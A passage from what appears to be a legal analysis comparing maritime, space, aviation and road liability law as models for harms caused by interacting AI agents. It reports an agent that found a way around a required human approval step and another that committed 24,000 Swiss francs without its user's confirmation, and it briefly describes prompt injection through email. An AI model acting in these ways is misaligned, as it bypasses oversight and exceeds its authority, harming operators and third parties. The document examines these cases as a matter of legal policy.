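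*Kiveli*'s owners also argued that the last turn was an understandable reaction in the agony of the moment. The law excuses a ship's wrong manoeuvre when another's misconduct has put it in sudden peril, but Bryan rejected the argument because *Kiveli*'s own neglect over the previous 22 minutes had caused the emergency. In *Monford Management Ltd v Afina Navigation Limited*, decided in March 2026, Foxton (2026) dismissed an appeal about the meaning of the head-on rule, so the division stands.

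No formula produces the number four, and Bryan described the exercise as a broad one that rests on common sense. A small change in the ratio can matter a good deal. In the example of owners A and B, a ratio of three to one would make A's share $600,000, which equals its own loss, so neither owner would pay the other.

A careless ship can also escape liability completely if its faults did not contribute to the collision. The law firm HFW describes another English case from 2025 in which the judge put 65 per cent of the blame on one ship and 35 per cent on a second. A third ship had committed minor faults but owed nothing because those faults had played no part in the collision.

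### The navigation rules that define fault

Bryan could compare the two ships because both officers had to follow the same detailed rules. The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, last rewritten in 1972, require every ship to keep a proper lookout, use its radar and act in ample time to avoid a collision. They also specify which ship must give way when one overtakes another or their paths cross. A breach counts as fault under the Convention if it helped cause the damage.

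The rules also require an officer to assume that a risk of collision exists if there is any doubt, and to treat a possible head-on meeting as a real one. Quadrant Chambers' *Avoiding a Head-On Collision* points out that both amateurs and professionals need to understand the head-on rule, and that it has to work for every power-driven vessel, whatever lights it carries.

Carey traces the rules to 1840, when steamships were making collisions more frequent and severe. Trinity House, the English pilotage authority, published steering rules that had no legal force. The following year, the admiralty judge Stephen Lushington announced that he would treat a steamship's failure to follow them as bad seamanship and hold its owner responsible. Parliament turned most of the rules into law in 1846. Britain issued a fuller code in 1863, and within five years 33 maritime nations had asked for their ships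 to be bound by it.

Officers must follow the rules and also take the precautions that good seamanship requires. They must depart from a rule when that is the only way to avoid immediate danger.

### Capped liability and mutual insurance

Once a court has divided the loss, a shipowner may be able to limit what it pays. Article 10 leaves such limits to national law and other treaties. Under the main modern treaty, the cap depends on the ship's size, and an owner loses its protection only if it caused the loss intentionally or recklessly.

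A cap weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose a ship has a 1 per cent yearly chance of carelessly doing $10 million of damage to others, and a precaution costing $50,000 a year would remove the risk. The precaution would prevent $100,000 of expected damage a year, so the owner should take it. But if the law caps the owner's liability at $3 million, the precaution saves the owner only $30,000 a year in expected damages, which is less than it costs. The owner may still take it to protect its own ship, which a collision would probably damage too. An operator whose AI agent damages somebody else's database often suffers no such loss itself.

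A cap on a shipowner's liability makes the largest possible bill predictable and therefore easier to insure. Trümper explains that a ship's hull insurance usually covers at least part of what its owner owes after a collision with another ship. Protection and indemnity clubs, in which shipowners insure one another, commonly cover damage to docks and other fixed objects. Claimants can have a court seize a ship until its owner answers the claim, but a wreck may be worth too little to help them. Rares therefore proposes letting third parties sue the insurers of a wrecked, badly damaged or abandoned ship directly, up to the amount of the cap.

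### When a ship has no crew

The Convention refers to ships "in fault", but Trümper observes that a ship can hardly be at fault itself. National law decides when the owner must answer for the people who run the ship. Remote control changes little, because a court can judge someone who makes a careless turn from an office on shore much as it would an officer on the bridge. Carey argues that the owner would be liable even if it had hired another company to run the ship from shore.

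Fault-based rules are harder to apply to a ship that navigates itself. The research vessel *Mayflower* crossed the Atlantic without a crew in 2022, using software that checks the navigation rules and chooses how to avoid danger. Carey doubts that such software can reliably tell when it should break a rule to prevent a collision, and warns that nobody may be able to find out why a self-learning system made its choice. According to Carey, the legal scholar Barış Soyer argues for strict liability because tracing fault through complex software would be slow and expensive, and because the system may behave in ways its designer never intended. Carey calls strict liability the logical solution, though a difficult one.

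To adopt strict liability, member states would have to change or leave the Convention, and strict liability in both directions would leave the less blameworthy owner in the earlier example with three quarters of the loss. A court could instead judge the ship's movements by the existing rules. The records from *Kiveli* would show a turn to port in a head-on meeting whether a person or a program had ordered it, and the court could still decide how much that turn contributed to the collision. It would lack some evidence of blameworthiness, such as the officer's singing, and would have to consider how carefully the owner had tested, maintained and supervised the system.

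The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code applies to cargo ships, though governments do not have to enforce it (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). It took effect on 1 July (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code*, 2026). IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032.

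Under the code, a master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even from shore. The adopted text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), defines an "agent" as a human or software that performs or supervises control actions. It gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones. Each autonomous ship needs a safety certificate, a clear description of the conditions in which it can operate, and a tested procedure for when it leaves those conditions. The code also covers record keeping and the explainability of software. It sets safety standards, while other law determines how losses are divided after a collision.

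### What carries over to AI agents

Dividing losses in proportion to fault doesn't depend on anything specific to ships. If the wholesaler's and the ice-cream maker's agents corrupt each other's delivery records, a court could add up the losses, assign shares of the fault and order one payment. Article 13 also has an obvious counterpart, since an agent can cause harm by provoking another agent into a damaging response without entering its systems.

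AI agents have no agreed equivalent of the navigation rules. Suppose both firms' agents find the same delivery slot free and write to the calendar at the same time. Neither has obviously done anything wrong, because there is no rule for which should have waited. A rule that the agent with the later request must withdraw would settle the matter, and so would the opposite rule, as long as both agents followed it. The same is true of the duty to turn to starboard. Until such rules exist, a court has to decide afterwards what each agent should have expected of the other, and operators can only guess the outcome.

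The history of the 1840 rules suggests that operators of AI agents need not wait for a treaty. An industry body could publish rules for common encounters between agents, and courts could begin treating a breach as evidence of carelessness. But ships meet in only a few ways, while agents may trade, negotiate, share files or compete for the same computer, so rules for agents would probably have to start with narrow settings, such as bookings or payments.

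Under the Convention, each side bears its own loss when the cause of a collision remains in doubt. This rule would also work badly for AI agents if their operators kept poor records, because an operator whose agent did most of the damage would gain from having no log. Ships carry voyage recorders, which make that outcome less likely.

Capped liability is the hardest part to copy. A shipowner's cap depends on the size of the ship, but size is a poor basis for capping liability for an AI agent, because even a small agent with the right password can do enormous damage. The cap limits what shipowners can claim, but it also protects them when their own ships are at fault. Operators of AI agents might accept that exchange among themselves, but a cap could only reduce what the florist recovers, because she has no agent.

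## How space, aviation and road law separate bystanders from other operators

Space law gives people on the ground a stronger claim than satellite operators have against each other. Road law in several European countries and aviation law in many places make a similar distinction. Ship collision law, by contrast, usually requires victims to prove fault whether or not they operate a ship. Space, road and aviation law are therefore the nearest existing models for a rule on AI agents that would treat bystanders differently from other operators.

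### What the Space Liability Convention provides

*Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Object* (1972) puts liability on the "launching State", which is any state that launches a space object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility. Only governments can claim under it, so a company that loses a satellite has to persuade its government to bring a claim. States have never amended the convention since opening it for signature in March 1972.

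Under Article II, a launching state "shall be absolutely liable to pay compensation" for damage that its space object causes "on the surface of the earth or to aircraft in flight". Absolute liability is strict liability with very few defences. An equivalent rule for AI agents would make the wholesaler compensate the florist for its flowers even if the wholesaler had tested every command its agent sent.

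Article III of the Liability Convention covers damage that one state's space object does to another state's space object, or to people and property on board, anywhere except on the earth's surface. The state whose object did the damage is "liable only if the damage is due to its fault" or to the fault of people for whom it is responsible. Under a similar rule for AI agents, if a wholesaler's agent and an ice-cream maker's agent corrupted each other's delivery records, each firm would have to prove that the other was at fault to recover its losses.

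Article IV applies when such an accident between two states' space objects also harms a third state. The first two states are "jointly and severally liable to the third State", and their liability is absolute for damage on the ground. Under the same rule, if both tenants' agents cut the florist's cooling, she could collect her whole $100,000 from either firm. The firms would then split that amount in proportion to fault, or pay $50,000 each if nobody could establish their shares of fault.

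A third state that loses a satellite gets less protection, because its claim is "based on the fault of either of the first two States". Suppose a bakery in the building also runs an agent, and loses its order records when the other two agents clash. Under the same rule, the bakery would have to prove that someone was careless, even though its own agent had no part in the clash.

Under Article VI, a launching state can reduce its absolute liability only to the extent that it proves the damage resulted from the victim's "gross negligence" or intent to cause damage. Under such a rule, the Modal customer whose unsecured endpoint OpenAI's agents used could recover in full unless leaving the endpoint open was grossly negligent. A launching state loses this defence if its activity broke international law, and an operator whose agent was hacking might likewise lose it.

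Under the Convention, the liability rule depends on what was hit and where, regardless of who owned it. A satellite company's office gets the same protection from falling debris as a farmhouse. By analogy, the wholesaler would be absolutely liable to the ice-cream maker if its agent melted the ice-cream maker's stock. The ice-cream maker would need to prove fault only if the two firms' agents had collided.

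*Outer Space, Liability for Damage* (Pedrazzi, 2008) explains that one satellite can have four or more launching states. One state may launch it, another may pay for the launch, a third may provide the territory and a fourth may own the launch site. All of them are jointly and severally liable. For an AI agent, the equivalent group might be the developer, the operator and the cloud provider.

The French delegation wanted a state that merely lent its territory or facilities to pay only as a last resort. Hailbronner (1970), in *Liability for Damage Caused by Spacecraft*, preferred to protect victims by making every participant liable, since a state that lends a launch site can ask for a promise of repayment. Australia obtained such a promise in 1964. A cloud provider could ask its customers for the same promise, but many could not afford to keep it.

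### Why the drafters treated satellites differently

The United States first proposed absolute liability for all damage caused by space objects. Most other delegations disagreed, and in 1968 the United States submitted a text that required fault when one space object damages another.

Hailbronner's reason for the split is that people on the ground are exposed to a dangerous activity and cannot protect themselves, whereas those who take part in space activities know the risks and have presumably accepted them. Pedrazzi describes people on the ground as "innocent victims". Hailbronner's argument resembles Fletcher's view that people who impose similar risks on each other should have to prove fault.

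Delegates also favoured absolute liability because negligence in space is hard to prove. That difficulty does not justify treating bystanders and other operators differently, because a satellite owner may find it just as hard as a farmer to discover what went wrong in another country's control room. The same is true of AI agents, since the ice-cream maker learns little from running its own agent about how the wholesaler tested a different one.

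The drafters disagreed about how to treat aircraft, which resemble satellites in some ways and buildings on the ground in others. Italy proposed a presumption of fault on the space object's side. Hailbronner supported this, reasoning that an aircraft's crew and passengers have not accepted the risks of spaceflight and the aircraft cannot dodge a space object, but that the crew should still take reasonable care near a launch site. The final text instead made liability absolute for harm to aircraft, as it did for harm to people on the ground.

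Delegates also argued about whether to cap liability. The United States wanted a cap, partly because earlier treaties on nuclear accidents had them, but a large majority opposed it and the Convention has none. Unlimited liability helps victims more when the defendant is a government than when it is a wholesaler with $30,000 in assets.

### Cosmos 954

The only publicly known claim under the Convention arose from the breakup of Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, over Canada on 24 January 1978. Canadian teams searched parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan until October. All but two of the fragments they recovered were radioactive, some of them enough to kill.

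The search and clean-up cost almost C$14 million, according to Canada's statement of claim, reproduced in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70 of this, excluding costs that it did not attribute solely to the satellite. In April 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and little more than a fifth of what Canada had spent. The agreement (Government of Canada, 1981) does not mention the Convention or any reason for the payment.

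Under absolute liability, Canada did not have to show that Soviet engineers had been careless, but it was still unclear what counted as damage. The debris had fallen on uninhabited land and hurt nobody, so Canada argued that making the land unfit for use was damage to property. Pedrazzi reports that this remained doubtful until 1992, when the UN General Assembly adopted principles under which compensation includes search and clean-up costs. Hugging Face could face a similar argument over the cost of rebuilding its servers and hiring forensic specialists.

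Canada also had no way to compel payment. If negotiations fail, either government can request a three-member Claims Commission, but its decision is binding only if both have agreed to be bound. No government had used this procedure when Pedrazzi wrote. There may have been other settlements, since Mondaq's *Yesterday's Alleged Russian Anti-Satellite Missile Test May Give Rise To Claims* reports a confidential one between a South American and an East Asian state over another fallen satellite.

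### The Iridium–Cosmos collision

On 10 February 2009, a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, collided with a defunct Russian one, Cosmos 2251, about 785 kilometres above Siberia. It was the first collision between two intact satellites. Under Article III of the Liability Convention, either side would have had to prove the other's fault to recover damages.

Russia blamed Iridium for failing to move its satellite, and pointed out that the Russian satellite couldn't steer and that international law did not require Russia to remove it from orbit. Iridium answered that it had no duty to avoid a collision even if it knew one was coming. Neither side had enough tracking data to prove its case, according to The Space Review's *Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 three years later*.

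*Too-Close Encounters of the Third Party Kind* (von der Dunk, 2010) points out that the usual meaning of fault produces an odd result here, since the owner of a working satellite in its proper orbit might be at fault for hitting a piece of junk. Fault implies a choice, and only Iridium could have chosen to move, because Cosmos 2251 had been out of control since about 1995. But Iridium needed a reason to move, and public American data predicted that the satellites would miss each other by 584 metres, with a margin of error of several kilometres.

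A forgotten AI agent could create the same problem. Suppose the wholesaler ends a project but leaves its agent running with a valid password, and years later the agent clashes with the ice-cream maker's. Only the ice-cream maker's staff are watching, so only they could have prevented the clash at the time. The wholesaler's mistake was not switching its agent off years earlier, and a court could find it at fault for that only if operators had a duty to switch off agents they no longer use.

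Von der Dunk also concludes that the Convention might not apply to the collision at all, because Russia was a launching state of both satellites. Iridium had bought its launch from Russia, which used its facility in Kazakhstan. A similar problem could arise if the law made developers liable and both operators had bought their agents from the same developer, which would then be on both sides of the dispute.

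No government has ever pursued a claim over the collision, according to LiveLaw's *Liability Without Accountability*. Iridium had a spare satellite ready, and Russia had lost only a defunct satellite.

Hertzfeld argues in *Fault Liability for Third Party Damage in Space* that fault liability will rarely, if ever, compensate an innocent third party whose satellite is damaged in orbit. He sees no unusual legal problem when two working satellites collide, although fault may be harder to establish than on the ground. But the space treaties do not define fault, set a standard of care or specify what evidence is sufficient. The closest they come to a standard is the requirement in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, reprinted by the United Nations (2008), that states act "with due regard to the corresponding interests" of others. The drafters of the Liability Convention saw no need for special rules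 on collisions in orbit because they thought them so unlikely.

The 2009 satellite collision is weak evidence that fault liability fails between satellite operators, because it is a single case and neither side had much to gain from suing. But the comparison with ships suggests that the lack of traffic rules for satellites matters to operators as well as to third parties. The judge in the *Kiveli* case could divide the blame because both officers were required to turn to starboard and instruments had recorded that one of them didn't. Satellites had no such rule in 2009, and the two sides had only rough estimates of where their satellites were.

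### Satellites that steer themselves

Orbits have become far more crowded since then, and software now does much of the steering. SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites made more than 355,000 avoidance manoeuvres in a year, almost one a week each (Pultarova (2026), in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*). SpaceX (2026) reported 207,152 manoeuvres to the US communications regulator for the six months to the end of May, according to Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*.

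A Starlink satellite moves when the estimated chance of a collision exceeds three in ten million, although SpaceX also considers how close the objects will pass. The industry benchmark is one in 10,000, more than 300 times higher. If a tribunal treated that benchmark as due care, an operator that ignored a one-in-20,000 warning would not be at fault, even though a Starlink satellite would have moved under SpaceX's policy.

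These systems depend on knowing where other satellites will be. In December 2025, a Chinese rocket released nine satellites, and one passed about 200 metres from Starlink-6079, about 560 kilometres up. SpaceX said that, as far as it knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with satellites already in orbit (*Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says* (2025)). The launch company, CAS Space, replied that it chooses launch times to avoid known objects, and that the close approach came nearly 48 hours after the satellites left its rocket. Starlink satellites steer themselves, but it is unclear whether the Chinese satellite could steer at all.

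If the two had collided, the United States would have had to prove that China was at fault. It could have argued that releasing satellites without sharing their paths showed no regard for others. China could have replied that no treaty required it to send SpaceX a forecast, and that by then the satellite's owner, not the launch company, was in charge. The second point would have mattered less under Article III, because China would probably have been responsible for both companies.

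Oktenli warns that when satellites steer themselves, one fleet's manoeuvre can invalidate another's forecast, prompt a second manoeuvre and create new close approaches. Two booking agents could similarly keep changing their reservations in response to each other. NASA has been testing a remedy for the satellite problem in the Starling 1.5 experiment, in which four small satellites coordinate manoeuvres with Starlink's while both sides steer autonomously.

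Oktenli thinks operators can use different thresholds but need to agree on who has accepted responsibility for moving, for how long, and when that arrangement ends. Such an agreement would also help establish fault, because an operator that had promised to move and didn't would have little defence. Redigonda, a contributor to *Space Liability*, by Bratu, Makapela and colleagues, suggests that tribunals could use voluntary guidelines, such as those a UN committee adopted in 2019, to judge whether a state had been careful.

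Sayers reported in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* (October 2026) that SpaceXAI's proposed solution to Starlink collisions needs its rivals' cooperation. That cooperation is needed soon, because there could be 70,000 satellites in low orbit by 2030, according to Semafor's *Chinese and Starlink satellites nearly collide in space* (2025).

### Aircraft

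Aviation law made the same distinction before spaceflight began. Under the Rome Convention of 1952, a person on the ground can recover from the operator of a foreign aircraft "upon proof only that the damage was caused by an aircraft in flight". The convention caps the operator's liability according to the aircraft's weight. If two aircraft collide and the wreckage hits a house, both operators are liable to the homeowner, much as under Article IV of the space treaty.

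The United States, Britain and Germany never joined the Rome Convention, but British and German law also impose strict liability for damage on the ground. Under a British bargain that dates from 1920, landowners cannot sue over ordinary flights at a reasonable height, but they can recover without proving negligence if an aircraft or something falling from it causes damage. A legislature could offer bystanders a similar bargain over AI agents. They would have to tolerate harmless contact, such as an agent reading a public website, but could recover for any damage without proving fault.

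Most American states now require proof of negligence even when an aircraft hits a house. Flying has become common and fairly safe, so it no longer meets the usual American test for strict liability. Legal systems can therefore choose whether to treat bystanders differently from operators, and some have stopped doing so.

No treaty governs liability between the operators of two aircraft that collide in the air. Hailbronner mentions a 1961 draft treaty that would have made operators liable to each other only for fault while keeping them absolutely liable to people on the ground, but states never adopted it. National laws apply instead, and they generally base liability on fault or divide the loss according to how much each aircraft contributed.

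The collision over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002 shows why clear rules matter when software gives instructions. A Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on course to collide, and both carried equipment that automatically coordinates an escape. The Russian crew received an automatic instruction to climb, and the cargo crew received one to descend. A Swiss air traffic controller, unaware of this, told the Russian crew to descend. They obeyed him, and 71 people died. Aviation authorities later clarified that pilots should follow the equipment when its instructions conflict with a controller's. Operators of AI agents will need a similar rule for when an agent's agreement with another agent conflicts with an order from the operator's staff.

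### Cars, pedestrians and cyclists

Road law in Germany, France and the Netherlands also favours people outside vehicles, but the three countries do it differently.

In Germany, section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, strictly liable for injury and property damage that arise from its operation. The keeper's only general defence is force majeure, an extraordinary external event such as a natural disaster. Until 2002, a keeper could also escape liability by proving that even an ideally careful driver could not have avoided the accident. Parliament then removed that defence for claims by pedestrians and cyclists, largely to protect children and older people, but kept it for claims between keepers.

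When two cars collide, section 17 divides the loss mainly according to how much each vehicle contributed to causing it. Fault increases a driver's share, but even a driver who did nothing wrong may bear part of the loss, because a moving car is dangerous in itself.

The French law of 5 July 1985, known as the Badinter Act, treats injured drivers differently from other victims. An injured pedestrian, cyclist or passenger recovers in full unless their own inexcusable fault was the only cause of the accident. Courts limit inexcusable fault to deliberate and exceptionally serious conduct. Victims under 16 or over 70 recover even then, unless they intended to be hurt. Injured drivers can also recover without proving that the other driver was at fault, but any fault of their own can reduce or eliminate their compensation.

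Article 185 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's owner or holder liable for harm to people and property outside it, except in cases of force majeure. It excludes damage to another moving vehicle and the people and property inside it, so drivers generally have to prove fault to recover from each other. The Dutch Supreme Court has ruled that a child under 14 recovers in full and an older pedestrian or cyclist recovers at least half, unless the victim acted intentionally or with recklessness close to intent.

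Suppose a 30-year-old cyclist is 80 per cent to blame for a collision with a car, and her injuries are valued at €50,000. In France she would normally receive the full amount, and in the Netherlands at least €25,000. In Germany, where a victim's own fault still counts, a court might award her €10,000.

These laws protect people better against injury than against property damage. Under the Badinter Act, a careless pedestrian recovers fully for a broken leg, but her carelessness can reduce what she receives for a broken laptop. Lawmakers had in mind people who may be badly hurt by a car that is barely scratched, and who are compensated by compulsory motor insurance. The florist risks losing flowers, not being injured, and the wholesaler may have no insurance. French road law would therefore support reducing the florist's claim if she had been careless, whereas the space treaty would do so only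 if she had been grossly negligent.

The Dutch exclusion applies only when the other vehicle is moving. The owner of a parked car can therefore use the stricter rule, just as a satellite owner can use Article II when debris hits its office. An operator whose agent was switched off, or was working on something else, would have a good argument for the same treatment.

### When nobody can establish the cause

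The rules between operators differ most when the cause of an accident is unknown. Suppose the wholesaler's and the ice-cream maker's agents clash, the wholesaler loses $20,000 and the ice-cream maker loses $60,000, and the logs don't show what happened.

Under the space treaty, the law of ship collisions and Dutch road law, each firm would bear its own loss because neither could prove fault. A German court that could not tell which vehicle had contributed more would often divide the total loss equally. French courts let each driver recover in full from the other when the circumstances of a collision are unknown, because neither has shown that the other was at fault.

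| Rule applied to the unexplained clash | Wholesaler's final loss | Ice-cream maker's final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Space treaty, ship collisions, Dutch road law | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| German road law, equal contributions | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| French road law | $60,000 | $20,000 |

Under the French approach, each firm is strictly liable for the other's loss, so the two exchange losses. This does little harm on French roads, where insurers pay. If the firms were uninsured, the one with the smaller loss would have to pay for the larger. Leaving each firm with its own loss can, as with ships, reward a firm that keeps no logs. Dividing the losses equally weakens that incentive, because a firm without records could still have to pay.

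The florist avoids this problem if she can show that both agents contributed to her loss, because Article IV lets her collect before the firms have worked out who was to blame. She would still have to trace the damage to their agents. In Hertzfeld's example, a fleck of paint cripples a satellite, and the satellite's owner would have to show where the fleck came from and perhaps persuade a court that it is legally a "space object".

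### When someone else takes control

If a hacker took over a satellite and crashed it into a city, the launching state would have to pay for the damage the hacker caused, because Article VI excuses the state only for the victim's misconduct. If the hacker steered the satellite into another satellite, Article III would apply, and the launching state would owe compensation only if it or someone for whom it was responsible had been at fault, for example by leaving the controls poorly protected.

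Older laws on vehicles deal with theft directly. Under the Rome Convention, someone who takes an aircraft without permission is liable for the damage, and the person entitled to use it is also liable unless he proves he took due care to prevent the theft. In Germany, a car thief is liable instead of the keeper, but the keeper remains liable too if his fault made the theft possible.

Suppose a hacker has a 3 per cent chance each year of taking over the wholesaler's agent and destroying the florist's $100,000 of flowers. A second password check costs $1,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1 per cent. The wholesaler would buy the check under any of these rules if courts treated it as part of due care. The wholesaler's expected yearly cost, including the check itself, would fall from $3,000 to $2,000 under the space rule and to $1,000 under the Rome and German rules. The remaining expected loss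 of $1,000 falls on the wholesaler under the space rule and on the florist under the other two, unless the hacker is caught and can pay.

The Rome rule suits AI agents better than the German one because it makes the operator prove that it was careful. The florist would have little chance of finding out how the wholesaler stored its passwords.

Theft is also harder to identify with an agent than with a car. A thief drives the car away, but an attacker may only hide an instruction in an email that the agent reads. The agent then keeps working for the wholesaler, using the wholesaler's passwords, while also following the attacker's instruction. German law does not excuse a keeper who entrusted the car to the driver. An operator that gives an agent access to a building's controls and lets it read strangers' emails has similarly chosen what to trust, so a court should hesitate to treat every successful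 trick as theft.

### Victims who fit neither group

Passengers are neither bystanders nor operators, and each of the three road laws treats them differently. France protects them almost as fully as pedestrians. Germany has made keepers strictly liable to all passengers since 2002, and before that only to paying ones. The Dutch rule excludes them. The space treaty also excludes foreigners who are helping to operate a space object, or who are near a planned launch or recovery at the launching state's invitation. Hugging Face's customers resemble passengers because they chose the company but not its defences.

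Some people use a machine without posing much danger to others. In 2021, France's highest civil court held that a woman hit by a car while using an electric wheelchair was not a driver, because the wheelchair was a medical device for a disabled person and not a motor vehicle. If she had been a driver, her own fault could have reduced her compensation. A court could reason similarly about someone whose phone assistant only reads messages aloud.

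A satellite owner whose craft is hit by debris from a collision between other satellites is in a worse position. It has to prove that one of the other operators was at fault, even though it may have had no chance to avoid the debris. According to von der Dunk, liability would depend on who was to blame for the original collision, not on which satellite the debris came from. The victim might therefore have to reconstruct a collision that happened decades earlier.

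Hertzfeld would make launching states strictly liable to such victims, while keeping fault liability between the states that launched the two colliding satellites. He expects this to encourage governments to require insurance, track their satellites and share data. He would exempt debris already in orbit, because states could not have regulated for strict liability before launch. The same change, applied to AI agents, would help the bakery whose records its neighbours' agents destroyed, since the bakery runs an agent but was a bystander to the clash.

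For less clear cases, the law could adopt the compromise in Italy's rejected proposal for aircraft and presume that the operator whose agent did the damage was at fault unless that operator proves otherwise. An online shop that invites agents to place orders has accepted some risk, but it can't see how visiting agents were tested. With this presumption, the shop could recover damages without seeing the operator's records, and a careful operator could use those records to defend itself.

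## Proving fault and cause when AI agents interact

Many of the laws described so far make an operator prove fault when it sues another operator. In common-law countries such as the United States, England and Singapore, the usual claim is negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care and took less care than that duty required, and that this carelessness caused a loss the law will compensate. If several parties were careless, the court divides the loss.

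Suppose that at midnight the wholesaler's agent asks to borrow the ice-cream maker's cooling until one o'clock, and the ice-cream maker's agent agrees. The cooling never comes back, and by morning $100,000 of ice cream has melted. The wholesaler's agent may have failed to return the cooling, or the ice-cream maker's agent may have ignored a message returning it. A fault in the building's online control panel could also have lost the message.

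### Duty and foreseeable harm

A duty of care usually requires that harm to the claimant was foreseeable. In Singapore, the parties must also have had a close enough relationship, which lawyers call proximity, and there must be no policy reason against a duty. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sets out these requirements. It records discussions among more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company staff whom IMDA brought together.

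The ice-cream maker could prove proximity with the lease, the control panel's list of users and the agents' earlier messages. A distant business that had never dealt with the wholesaler would find this harder. IMDA's group worried that a duty to everyone an agent might reach would be a duty to the world at large. Herbosch notes that American law imposes a general duty of reasonable care on people who create a risk of physical harm. Where there is no such risk, an operator's duty depends on its relationship with the victim, so a duty is easier to establish in a claim for melted stock than in one for lost bookings.

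Courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable and ignore the exact way it came about, so an operator can be liable even if nobody could have foreseen exactly what its agent did. In one of IMDA's examples, a company would expect that its trading agent might cause financial losses, even though it would not expect the agent to steal from other users' accounts. Likewise, spoiled stock is a foreseeable result of letting an agent control a building's cooling.

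Herbosch argues that existing tort law can cope with AI agents if courts refine it in places. He thinks many scholars exaggerate how much AI differs from older products. But he assumes that AI systems perform specific tasks with easily identified dangers, and accepts that his argument may weaken as agents become more autonomous. General-purpose agents already fit that assumption poorly. One member of IMDA's group described an agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering's approval to release the fix. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval step.

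Some members of the group argued that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds or uses one has foreseen even its unexpected behavior. That reasoning is too broad unless a court also identifies a type of harm, because it would make every loss foreseeable.

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, proposes making foreseeability easier to establish at the duty stage, where an American judge can end a case before a jury hears it. State courts take different approaches:

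- Oregon's courts in effect presume foreseeability at this stage, and Abungu would leave that rule alone.
- Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but let policy reasons defeat it. Abungu would allow this only in extraordinary cases, such as those that raise serious national security concerns.
- New York's courts examine the particular facts before they recognise a duty. Abungu would have them accept broad categories of foreseeable harm instead, such as physical injury from an agent's malfunction or misuse.

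Juries would still consider foreseeability when they decided whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote from its conduct.

Abungu argues that developers choose to build opaque systems because they value accuracy and efficiency over predictability, so they should not escape liability by pointing to the resulting unpredictability. The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to dropping foreseeability from the duty stage, partly because nobody can guard against a harm they can't foresee. Abungu answers that developers could still take general precautions, such as using more transparent models.

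The proposals cover only personal injury claims against developers. The argument about opaque design applies equally well to property damage such as melted ice cream, but Abungu also relies on the special protection tort law gives to people's bodies and minds, which doesn't help a business. An operator that runs its own opaque agent has also accepted some of the unpredictability it complains about.

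### The operator's set-up and supervision

The ice-cream maker might argue that the wholesaler set up or supervised its agent badly. Herbosch would ask whether the wholesaler could reasonably rely on this agent for this job with this much supervision. The evidence would include the agent's instructions, its permission to change other tenants' cooling, and any alerts that staff ignored.

There is good reason to start with the operator, because the wholesaler chose the job and decided what its agent could access, and a court can understand a list of permissions without studying the model. But Herbosch points out that people are bad at watching routine work continuously, and that people who get frequent warnings learn to ignore important ones. He would therefore relax the standard of care slightly for repetitive tasks. IMDA's group discussed matching supervision to risk, with human approval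 only for significant decisions. The wholesaler's approval step for changes outside its own room would fit that approach.

### The developer's design

The fault may instead lie in the agent's design. Herbosch gives developers a duty to build reliable software and a duty to tell operators how to use it safely. No single score measures reliability. He gives the example of software that reads medical scans, where a false alarm leads to an unnecessary check-up but a missed tumour can cause serious harm. A court would have to consider the kinds of mistakes a design leads to as well as how many.

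*Acting with AI* proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that would be easier to check. An agent's design would have to:

- obtain a person's confirmation before any high-risk action, such as one that is irreversible, affects third parties or has serious financial or legal consequences;
- show how certain its recommendations are and where they came from;
- check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goals; and
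- keep records that nobody can secretly alter.

In one case the paper describes, a man asked his agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A confirmation step would have prevented this, and a court could examine the product to see whether it had one. But read literally, the standard would require confirmation for almost everything one operator's agent does to another's, because the other operator is a third party. That would remove much of the reason for using agents.

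A developer can correct a flaw for all its customers at once, which is a strong reason to hold it responsible. It can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors build agents the same way, since Abungu notes that courts have often held that a whole industry's custom can be careless. But the ice-cream maker would have difficulty proving fault, because the developer holds the test results and training data and may refuse to disclose its code. Even with full access, according to IMDA, an expert could not say how many training examples would have been enough.

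### The agent's conduct, judged like an employee's

A court could also judge the agent's conduct as it would an employee's. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. The ice-cream maker would then only have to show that a competent night manager would have returned the cooling. The agents' messages and commands might be enough to prove this.

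In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a policy argument for this approach without fully committing to it. A company is liable for a human worker's mistakes, so if it were not liable for the mistakes of an AI agent doing the same job, the law would reward it for replacing the worker.

The main legal obstacle is that an AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't commit a wrong for which someone else becomes liable. Judges or legislators would have to extend vicarious liability by analogy, and they might choose a different analogy. *Acting with AI* compares an agent that receives only a goal and chooses its own methods to an independent contractor, whose client usually isn't liable for the contractor's methods. If the agent abandons the goal, the paper compares it to an employee on a private errand and would make the developer strictly liable.

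The contractor analogy is weak because a victim can sue a real contractor, but an agent owns nothing unless the law gives it a company of its own. *Acting with AI* proposes letting victims seek compensation from the developer, while holding operators partly responsible if they knowingly gave an agent blanket authority. An operator could still reduce its liability by giving vague instructions and leaving the agent to work out the details.

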